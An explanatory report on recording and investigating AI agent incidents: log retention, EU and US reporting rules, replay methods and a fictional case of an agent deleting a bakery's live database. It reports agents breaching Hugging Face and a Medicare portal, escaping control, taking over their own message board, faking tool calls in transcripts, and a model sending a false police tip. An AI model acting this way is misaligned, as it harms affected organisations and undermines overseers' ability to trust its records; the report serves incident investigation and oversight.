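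The same separation should apply to staff, so that whoever administers the agents does not also administer the log. NIST, CISA and the NSA asked for tamper-resistant logs in guidance published in October 2026, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). An operator can test the log's protection by telling an agent to delete a dummy record. The attempt should fail and raise an alarm.

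### Sensitive conversations and zero retention

People tell AI assistants about illnesses, debts and disputes with their employers. Intruders can steal stored records of these conversations, staff can read them and courts can demand them. EU data protection law forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it.

But faults can take a long time to surface. In one testing incident that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and Anthropic detected it only in late September, as Hoefer recounts. If the records had been kept for only 30 days, they would already have been deleted. If half of the remaining unnoticed faults are discovered each month, records kept for 30 days would still be available on discovery for 50% of faults, those kept for 90 days for 88%, and those kept for 180 days for 98%. An operator can replace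 this assumed discovery rate with one based on the delays in its own past incidents.

Some customers, such as hospitals and law firms, negotiate zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not store their inputs and outputs after replying. The provider may still keep timings, token counts and version labels. If such a customer's agent goes wrong, the provider's engineers may be able to tell which version ran and when, but not what the agent read, so the customer has to keep the full record itself.

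The contract could allow the provider to keep a hash of each exchange. After an incident, the customer would produce its copy, and the provider could confirm that the copy matched without having stored the text. Software should mix a random number into each hash, because otherwise anyone with the hash could guess a short text such as "yes" and check whether it matched.

Other companies keep the text but limit who may read it. Such limits slowed Anthropic's engineers when they were tracing the serving faults of 2025. Arranging emergency access in advance shortens the delay. For example, an on-call engineer could open the records of specific requests after giving a reason, while software notifies a second person and adds the access to the tamper-evident log.

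### The order to keep ChatGPT's deleted conversations

On 13 May 2025 US Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, until further notice. The order overrode OpenAI's usual policy of erasing conversations within 30 days of a user deleting them. The *New York Times* had sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and the news organisations in the case wanted evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles.

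The order covered ChatGPT's free and individual paid plans and most API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the case, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June.

The parties later agreed to end OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations. The duty stopped on 26 September 2025, and Judge Wang approved the agreement on 9 October. OpenAI still had to hold what it had already saved and keep preserving data from certain accounts the news organisations had identified.

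The dispute then turned to whether OpenAI had to hand over conversations. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Judge Stein upheld that order on 5 January 2026.

A court can therefore suspend a provider's promise to delete conversations after 30 days, but a provider that never stored a conversation has nothing to preserve. The order also did not make the extra data available for investigating faults, because OpenAI kept it in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

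European regulators now have a comparable power. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, allows the EU's AI Office to order some operators to keep all data the office considers necessary for checking their compliance. This applies mainly to systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, and to systems within very large online platforms and search engines.

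### Hiding details without losing the evidence

Besides deleting records, operators can protect the people in them with redaction software, which replaces names, card numbers and other identifying details with placeholders. The software will miss some details. If a million requests a day contain a passport or card number and it catches 99%, 10,000 remain in the log every day. Redaction can also remove evidence of what caused a fault. If the assistant cancelled the wrong booking because two travellers had the same surname, investigators could not see this once every name had been replaced with "[NAME]". Giving each person a consistent code, such as "Traveller A", preserves more information, but a code for the whole name would still hide the shared surname. Redacted text is also a poor basis for replay, since the model would receive a different input from the original.

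The airline could keep the complete text and encrypt each traveller's conversations with a different key. A group that does not run the assistant would hold the keys and release one only for a specific investigation. Destroying a key makes every copy of that traveller's text unreadable, including backups. The hash chain stays intact because software can compute it from the encrypted records. The airline has to avoid losing keys by accident, which would also make the text unreadable.

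Separate keys make it hard to search across many people's records. If an outsider has planted an instruction in the fare rules, investigators may need to find every conversation in which the assistant read it, and they cannot search the text without the keys. Leaving document hashes, software versions and tool names unencrypted would let them find the affected conversations first and request the keys only for those.

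Aggregate analysis lets staff study conversations without reading them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic described such a system in *Clio* (2024). It has four main steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out identifying details.
2. Software turns the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones.
3. A model gives each group a title and a description, and software discards groups that contain too few users or conversations.
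4. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any that could still identify someone.

Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics were already known. It reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Anthropic also used it to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation looked like a violation.

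Removing small groups also hides rare faults. A minimum group size of 1,000, for example, would hide a fault that produces 100 examples a day. A summary may also omit the sentence that caused the fault. Clio can show an operator which subjects deserve attention, but the operator still needs the interaction record to explain a single cancelled booking.

| Method | What an investigator can still do | What becomes harder |
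|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Follow most of the steps | Exact replay, and faults involving names or numbers |
| Separate keys | Read everything, once someone releases the key | Quick access, and searches across many people |
| Aggregate analysis | See patterns in millions of conversations | Finding rare faults or explaining a single case |
| Zero retention | Use timings and versions, if the provider keeps them | Anything that requires the text, unless the customer stored it |

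For an agent that can spend money or delete data, separate keys are probably the best default, because they preserve the exact text. Redaction suits the copies that engineers use for everyday debugging.

### What EU law requires

The logging duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products (listed in Annex I) and AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit scoring and border control (Annex III). An assistant that changes flights is on neither list, so the airline would have none of the duties below.

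The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. These events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. Only remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, has a minimum list of contents: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Providers of other systems decide which events are relevant, and the article does not explicitly require the full text of prompts and answers, so an operator might comply with a log that contains too little to explain a wrong answer.

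*Article 19* requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

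*Article 72*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon, requires providers to actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. The digital omnibus dropped a planned compulsory template for providers' monitoring plans. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

The omnibus also postponed the logging duties, which were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Articles 12, 19 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and reporting, kept the original date and so formally already apply. However, the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed too, and the Act will cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the new dates, so the monitoring and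 reporting duties will probably bind hardly anyone before December 2027. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

The European Union gave unfinished technical standards as one reason for the delay. Companies that follow an officially recognised standard can presume they meet the matching legal requirement. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging, had reached its final draft, while its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was at the earlier enquiry stage.

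StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes the international draft as setting out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events, for use alongside a risk management system. The European draft is the one intended to support the AI Act. According to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, the European draft covers how to choose which events to record, and distinguishes changes inside the system, such as in its performance, from changes in its users or surroundings. Operators can use both drafts for planning, but the details are likely to change.

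### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The European Commission's text of *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system is linked, or reasonably likely to be linked, to the incident. The final deadline runs from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The first report may be incomplete.

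California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the models trained with the most computing power to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 use essentially the same definition but set a shorter deadline.

| Rule | Incident | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
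|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Serious incident | 15 days | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
| EU, Article 73 | Death | 10 days | As above |
| EU, Article 73 | Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days | As above |
| EU, Article 55, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | Without undue delay | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | In force |
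| California, SB 53 | The same, with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Begins in 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Begins in 2027 |

A short deadline does not guarantee prompt reporting, because it runs only from when a company discovers the incident. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip in early October, soon after detecting it but more than two months after the start of July. Prompt reporting therefore depends on how well a company monitors its systems.

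Article 73 also protects evidence. After reporting an incident, a provider must investigate but may not alter the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes until it has informed the authorities. The rule concerns changes made as part of an investigation, so an emergency rollback to stop further harm is probably allowed. The operator should still save the faulty version, its prompts and its settings before rolling back.

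### Incidents that the rules miss

The best-known incidents of 2026 happened during testing. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argued in August that the intrusion probably fell outside the AI Act's reporting rules because the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Küsters contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as in certified operations.

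The exemption is not yet settled in practice. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI reported the intrusion to the AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They add that the intrusion may not count as a "serious incident", because it caused no death, infrastructure failure or comparable harm. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches in the term, but it is not binding.

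The American thresholds are also high. Under SB 53, a model escaping its developer's control counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls can count without any injury, but only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count. Fischer and Presta conclude that no agent's escape so far has clearly met the definition. The cases they cite include an OpenAI agent that breached the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system. OpenAI took a month to tell the government and did so through a general public inbox.

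High thresholds spare authorities many trivial reports, but they also exclude the near-misses that the voluntary October guidance covers. Near-misses can show, before anyone gets hurt, which controls keep failing.

Companies also have reasons to report as little as possible. A candid report sets out what failed, when staff learned of it and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor could use all of this. Matias and Zhang believe that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports cheaper to file and setting strong conflict-of-interest standards.

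Even a willing company may hold only part of the record. Suppose a bank uses another company's model to assess loan applications. The bank has the applications and decisions, the model's provider has the hardware and filter logs, and a third company runs the database that the system searches. Each could keep all its own records for six months without anyone having a complete trace. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the developer may have no records of use. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting duties to cover every organisation in the supply chain.

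Until the law does so, the bank's contracts should require all three companies to record the same identifier for each request, keep their records for the same period and stop deleting relevant ones as soon as any of them reports an incident. The contracts should also set a deadline, such as two working days, for handing the records to whoever leads the investigation.

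## Reconstructing an incident from the records

In this fictional example, a hosting company runs an agent that manages its customers' databases. An employee of a bakery chain asks the agent to "delete the old orders database". The agent instead deletes the database that the bakery's shops are using, so they can no longer take orders. The steps for investigating this incident would be the same in a real case.

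The bakery had two databases. Orders-1 dated from 2023, while orders-2 began as a test in January and became the live system in May. The employee wanted to get rid of orders-1. By the afternoon, the hosting company's staff had four possible explanations. The request may have been ambiguous, the agent may have relied on an out-of-date inventory page, it may have had permission to delete too much, or the new model version that arrived the night before may have behaved differently.

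### Saving the evidence before repairing the damage

The bakery wants its orders back at once, but if engineers rush to restore the backup onto the original disk, they may overwrite the database's own log and destroy evidence. They should copy that disk first, or restore the backup to a new one.

The engineers also need to save anything that someone might change in the next few hours. They start with the inventory page and its edit history, because a colleague who hears about the incident may immediately correct the page to help. Next they save the agent's prompt, permissions, tool code and trace, and the exact model version. They then suspend automatic deletion of records, ask the model's provider to do the same, and give a hash of each copy to someone outside the team. They revoke the agent's credentials so that it cannot alter anything.

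A copy of the records is weaker evidence if it was made after the AI system could have altered them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relied on a copy of the message board that OpenAI's agents had used during the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, but its agents had gained administrator access to the machines that ran the board by 19 July. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

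### Putting every record on one clock

Investigators can measure the difference between the agent server's clock and the database server's from any exchange that both machines logged. Suppose the agent's server sends a command at *a*₁ and gets the reply at *a*₂, while the database server logs the command at *d*₁ and its reply at *d*₂. If the messages take equally long in both directions, the database clock is ahead by

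[(*d*₁ − *a*₁) + (*d*₂ − *a*₂)] ÷ 2

The agent's server sent the delete command at 14:03:10.200 and got a reply at 14:03:10.320. The database server logged the command's arrival at 14:03:52.260 and sent its reply at 14:03:52.300. Its clock is therefore an estimated (42.060 + 41.980) ÷ 2 = 42.02 seconds ahead of the agent's server. The messages spent 0.08 seconds in transit, so the estimate is wrong by at most half of that, 0.04 seconds.

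After the correction, the connection from the bakery's ordering software to orders-2 comes 22 seconds before the deletion. The uncorrected time in the database log, 14:03:30, puts it 20 seconds after.

| Time on the agent's clock | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| May | Bakery makes orders-2 its live database | Bakery's change log |
| Monday, 22:00 | Provider switches to a new model version | Version field in the interaction records |
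| Tuesday, 14:01:50 | Employee asks the agent to delete "the old orders database" | Trace |
| 14:02:05 | Agent reads the inventory page, which lists orders-2 as a test | Trace |
| 14:02:31 | Agent checks orders-2 and finds no connections | Trace and database log |
| 14:02:48 | Ordering software connects to orders-2 | Database log, corrected |
| 14:03:10 | Agent deletes orders-2 | Trace and database log |

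Some records don't show when each action happened. METR's transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each agent's run, so the investigators devised a way to estimate the time of each action and checked its estimates against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls.

Wherever possible, two separate systems should confirm an important event. METR estimated that more than 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately faked, so that the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. All the fakes it found were small, obvious tests. In the bakery's case, the database's own log confirms that the agent's command arrived and deleted orders-2.

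### What the agent had read and what was true

Investigators know how the incident ended, so they can easily assume the agent had information it never received. Comparing the agent's input with the facts prevents this mistake.

| Question | In the agent's input at 14:03:10 | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Which database is live? | Orders-1 | Orders-2 |
| Is anyone using orders-2? | Nobody, as of 14:02:31 | The ordering software, since 14:02:48 |
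| Is there a recent backup? | Nothing | One from 11 hours earlier |

On this evidence, choosing orders-2 was a reasonable reading of the request, but deleting it without confirming the name or looking for a backup was careless. The same comparison helps in investigating other machines, such as the Cruise car, which pulled over because its software had registered a side impact.

Reconstructing an agent's input can be hard. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent's instructions in a test may come from the task, the surrounding software and the model's provider, so no single party necessarily holds them all. The same is true of many deployed agents.

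In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how incomplete records affect the investigation of failures. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and had experts mark the step at which each failure became inevitable. An automated investigator found that step in 30% of cases when it had the complete records, but in only 17% when it had the agents' outputs without their inputs or a description of the system. The group also judged that at least 21% of the 184 failures in an older collection could not be reliably explained from outputs alone.

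### Which record tests which explanation

| Explanation | Records needed | What they show here | If they are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | Exact wording; the agent's written reasoning | The request names no database, and the agent took "old" to mean "no longer in use" | The employee may have asked for orders-2 by name |
| Out-of-date page | Text as retrieved; page history; bakery's change log | The page was five months out of date | If someone has since corrected the page, the agent seems to have ignored it |
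| Excessive permission | Credentials used; permissions in force | The agent could delete any database without approval | The agent may have used someone else's access |
| New model version | Version behind this run and earlier ones | The new version started 16 hours before the deletion | Nobody can tell whether the model changed, or which version to test |

These records establish what the agent read and which version ran, but not how each affected what the agent did. The model changed on Monday night, but the old version might have done the same thing. The explanations can also all be true. The permission explains how the agent was able to delete a live database, and the request and the page may explain why it picked orders-2.

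Investigators need a prediction from each explanation to tell them apart. If the new model version caused the incident, the old version should behave differently on the same input. If the page caused it, the new version should choose orders-1 after reading a corrected page. Investigators should also search the input for anything that none of the four explanations covers, such as an instruction planted by an outsider.

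### Changing one thing at a time

The investigators rebuild both databases on an isolated machine, give the model its recorded input up to the moment before it chose a database, and let it continue. They do this 100 times, then another 100 times for each change. Here are some invented results:

| Condition | Runs in which the agent tries to delete orders-2 |
|---|---|
| Everything as recorded | 62 |
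| Request names orders-1 | 3 |
| Inventory page corrected | 1 |
| Previous model version | 58 |
| Deletion requires a person's approval | 61, all held for approval |

Naming the database or correcting the page would almost certainly have prevented the deletion on its own. It makes no sense to give each a percentage of the blame, because naming the database removes 59 of the 62 failures and correcting the page removes 61.

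The previous version made the mistake almost as often as the new one, so the update was clearly not the main cause. The gap was four points, with a margin of error of about 14 points for 100 runs on each side, so the update might have lowered the risk by as much as 10 points or raised it by as much as 18. Without this test, the update would have looked suspicious because of its timing.

Investigators need more replays to reproduce a rare failure. If the failure happens in 2% of runs, they need about 150 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

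### Why a replay may differ from the original

The agent's tools and data may have changed since the incident. Investigators can feed the model the recorded tool results, but this works only while it repeats the original steps. If it instead checks the connections to orders-1, they have no recorded result to give it and need a working copy of the system, which is expensive to build. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, letting the automated investigator rerun the system raised its success rate at finding the step from 30.3% to 33.3%, a much smaller gain than it got from complete records.

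The model may also be unavailable. METR's investigators could not query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented them from replaying the incident with that model. A customer who uses a model through an API has the same problem when the provider retires a version. The hosting company should run its tests on the old version as soon as possible, or ask the provider to keep it available.

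The same model can give different outputs for the same input, even at temperature zero, because batch size affects rounding. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains that when the batch is large, each of the chip's cores can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each request's numbers among several cores and combine their subtotals, which can change the rounding.

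In the lab's test, 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" produced 80 different answers. All the answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The most common complete answer appeared only 78 times. These differences were harmless, but an agent's runs could diverge in the same way, with some choosing orders-1 and others orders-2.

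The lab made the software deterministic, so that identical requests always get identical answers, by rewriting the three kinds of operation in the model that add up long lists of numbers: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention.

The deterministic software was slower. On one chip, a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. A better attention routine cut the 55 seconds to 42.

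Deterministic software lets investigators reproduce an incident exactly only if the live service was already using it and the replay runs on the same hardware and software versions. If investigators turn it on afterwards, they get the same answer every time, but it may not be the answer the customer got. Deterministic software is slower, so an operator might use it for an agent that can delete databases but not for one that only answers questions. Without it, investigators have to compare failure rates over many runs, as in the bakery case.

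### Stating how sure the investigators are

A report on the bakery's database should keep its findings apart according to the evidence behind them:

- **Recorded directly:** The agent deleted orders-2 at 14:03:10, without approval, after reading a page that wrongly listed it as a test.
- **Supported by replay:** A corrected page or a request that named orders-1 would very probably have prevented the deletion.
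- **Unresolved:** The new model version may have made the mistake somewhat more or less likely.
- **Outside the records:** Nobody has yet explained why the page stayed wrong for five months.

If the provider had already retired the previous version, the third finding would have to be "unknown", because being unable to test the update does not clear it. The hosting company can still require approval for deletions straight away, without waiting for an answer, because this reduces the danger under all four explanations.

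### How well models find the cause on their own

Reading a trace takes people a long time. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that three experts spent 84 hours in total examining 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, or about 27 minutes per failure. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgements.

The experts were looking for the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let *τ*⁽ⁱ⁾ be the same run with step *i* corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The decisive step is then

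*i** = the smallest *i* for which *Z*(*τ*⁽ⁱ⁾) = 0

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether language models could find the same errors. They tried three methods: showing a model the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time until it spotted a mistake, and having it repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the error. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step.

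Two papers from October 2026 report much better results on the same collection. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces the final failure back through the steps that supplied its information. A model marks where an error entered, where later steps passed it on and where an agent corrected it. It also looks for loops in which agents kept trying without making progress. This leaves up to four possible causes, and the model judges which repair would have prevented the failure.

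Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply prompted newer models. The table compares the two papers' results with random guessing, as reported by Liao and colleagues. The short runs average about nine steps, and the longer set includes runs of up to 130 steps.

| Method | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, longer runs | Step, longer runs |
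|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Liao and colleagues, using GPT-4o | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Best 2026 model in Zheng and colleagues' tests | 66.7% | 52.4% | 82.1% | 39.3% |

The last row combines the best scores of different models: Claude Opus 5 for naming the agent, GPT-5.6 Terra for steps in short runs and Claude Opus 4.8 for steps in longer ones. The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short runs and 28 longer ones. If so, one more correct answer would raise a score on the longer runs by 3.6 points, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, newer models with a plain prompt seem to do about as well as an elaborate method built on an older model.

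Models may also contain more information about the failure than their answers show. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a small Qwen model. On short runs, the classifier identified the faulty step 47.6% of the time, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time. This comparison favours the classifier, because it had learned from labelled failures in the same collection. The model's own score rose to 30.2% when the researchers strengthened the link between the parts of the model that attended to the faulty step and those that produced the answer.

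The bakery used a single agent, so identifying the responsible agent doesn't help investigators. They need to find the step where it went wrong, which the best models still misidentify in about half of short runs and more than half of longer ones. Investigators can use the models' answers as a list of possible steps to test by replay.

Which step is to blame also depends on the definition. Suppose a second agent had to check every deletion and approved this one. Zhang and colleagues would blame the earlier choice of orders-2, because correcting it would have saved the database. Chen and colleagues would blame the check, because it was the last chance to save the database. Neither definition covers the person who failed to update the page in May, since that mistake is not a step in the agent's run.

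### Checking the automated readers

After the deletion, the hosting company will want to know whether the agent has also acted on out-of-date pages for other customers. Its staff can't read all 40,000 traces, so they use a scanner, which is a program or language model that searches the traces for one pattern.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure in which analysts define their purpose, organise the logs, read some of them, narrow the question, build a scanner to search for the relevant pattern, validate it and analyse the results. They read logs before building the scanner because people often guess wrongly what the pattern will look like. In the paper's example, a search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many cases of an agent refusing a task, because models also refused in other words or stopped making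 progress.

Some scanners that use language models begin doing the task in the transcript instead of assessing it, and some report things that are not in it. Dubois and colleagues recommend giving the scanner a detailed definition with examples, dividing long transcripts into parts, and requiring the scanner to cite the passage behind each finding.

People then need to check a sample from every category of result, including the traces that the scanner did not flag. Suppose the scanner flags 200 of the 40,000 traces and people confirm 120. They then read 400 of the other 39,800 and find two more cases. That suggests the scanner missed about 2/400 × 39,800 = 199 cases, more than the 120 it found. With only two cases in the sample, the true number could be from about 25 to 700, so the company should read more traces before telling its other customers that they are safe.

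The people checking the scanner should not see its verdicts first, and several of them should judge any question on which reasonable people disagree. If the company changes the model behind the scanner, it must repeat the validation.

Kirgis and colleagues add that people should test the final definition on traces that weren't used to write it. They say that when an event is rare and false positives are easy to dismiss, as with database deletion, the analyst should concentrate on not missing any cases. They also warn against claiming causation without an experiment. If deletions are more common in long runs, for example, difficult jobs may be causing both.

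Their own study shows how easily analysts can blame an agent for faults in the test. They examined 13 models on a test in which agents act as customer service staff for an airline, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. Some expected answers contradicted the airline's policy. When those tasks were removed, the average share of tasks that a model completed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Investigators should therefore confirm that the agent did something wrong before they look for the cause.

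### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion tested these methods on a very large incident. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They agreed on seven questions with the company in advance, including what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI paid no fee but gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

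The team's main sources were a copy of 1.2 million entries from the message board, which formed more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. The team could work out how a plan had spread by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

For the first two visits, the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected because the agents had used the message board. The team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this, the team concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. The larger set led the team to revise and expand its report significantly.

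People could not read that much text, so the team gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. One agent missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and one failed to make clear that an agent's action had been malicious. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the team could not rule out that it lied in its analysis.

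Kirgis and colleagues argue that a model that is unreliable as an agent can still read logs well, because looking for one specific behaviour is easier than acting over thousands of steps. METR's experience is consistent with this argument but shows its limits. METR's analysis agents had to find what mattered in an enormous record and describe it fairly, which is much harder than answering a narrow question. METR believes that a person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but that nobody could have done the work in six days without the agents.

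The agreement set other limits. OpenAI chose the period from 26 June to 13 July, although the improvised message boards dated back to May and agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The team did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but METR stated that nothing removed was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

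### Investigation without blame

Airlines cannot set the terms of a crash investigation in this way. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which contains the International Civil Aviation Organization's (ICAO) rules for investigations, the sole objective of an inquiry is to prevent accidents, not "to apportion blame or liability". The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation, through an authority independent of the aviation regulator. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built can send representatives, and so can the airline's country. The authority should publish its final report within a year if possible.

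Annex 13 also restricts the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements for purposes other than investigation, so that people can speak openly. Courts and regulators can still hold people responsible in separate proceedings.

The same reasoning applies inside the hosting company. The engineer who switched the bakery's databases in May may be the only person who can explain why the inventory page stayed wrong. The engineer may not have known that the page existed, or that an agent was reading it. An engineer who expects to be fired is unlikely to admit that, so the next customer's page will go out of date in the same way.

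In GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, Zaheed Kara proposes rules that would bring AI closer to aviation. Kara notes that the EU's reporting rules do not require an outside investigation, and that developers need not routinely share what they learn. The brief recommends that governments:

- require reports of near misses, and of incidents during training, testing and internal use;
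- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- require more reliable ways of attributing actions to particular agents;
- specify which data developers must preserve;
- try out "safe harbour" arrangements, which offer some legal protection in return for early and candid reports;
- require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and spread the lessons across the industry.

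According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and examine the worst in depth, including how training and deployment conditions produced the behaviour. Ideally, independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them.

Parts of aviation's system for investigating crashes would be hard to copy for AI. Crash investigators can recover the wreckage and read the flight recorder themselves, while the evidence of an AI incident is usually stored on the developer's computers, and the developer may be the only one able to run the model. Independent investigators would therefore need a legal right to the records and to a working copy of the model, and the skill to use them.

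Safe harbour also needs limits. If it protected a company from all consequences, the company could neglect its safeguards and escape liability by reporting the resulting incident. Annex 13 suggests a narrower arrangement, in which the law restricts how others may use a candid statement but the bakery can still sue over its lost orders using other evidence.
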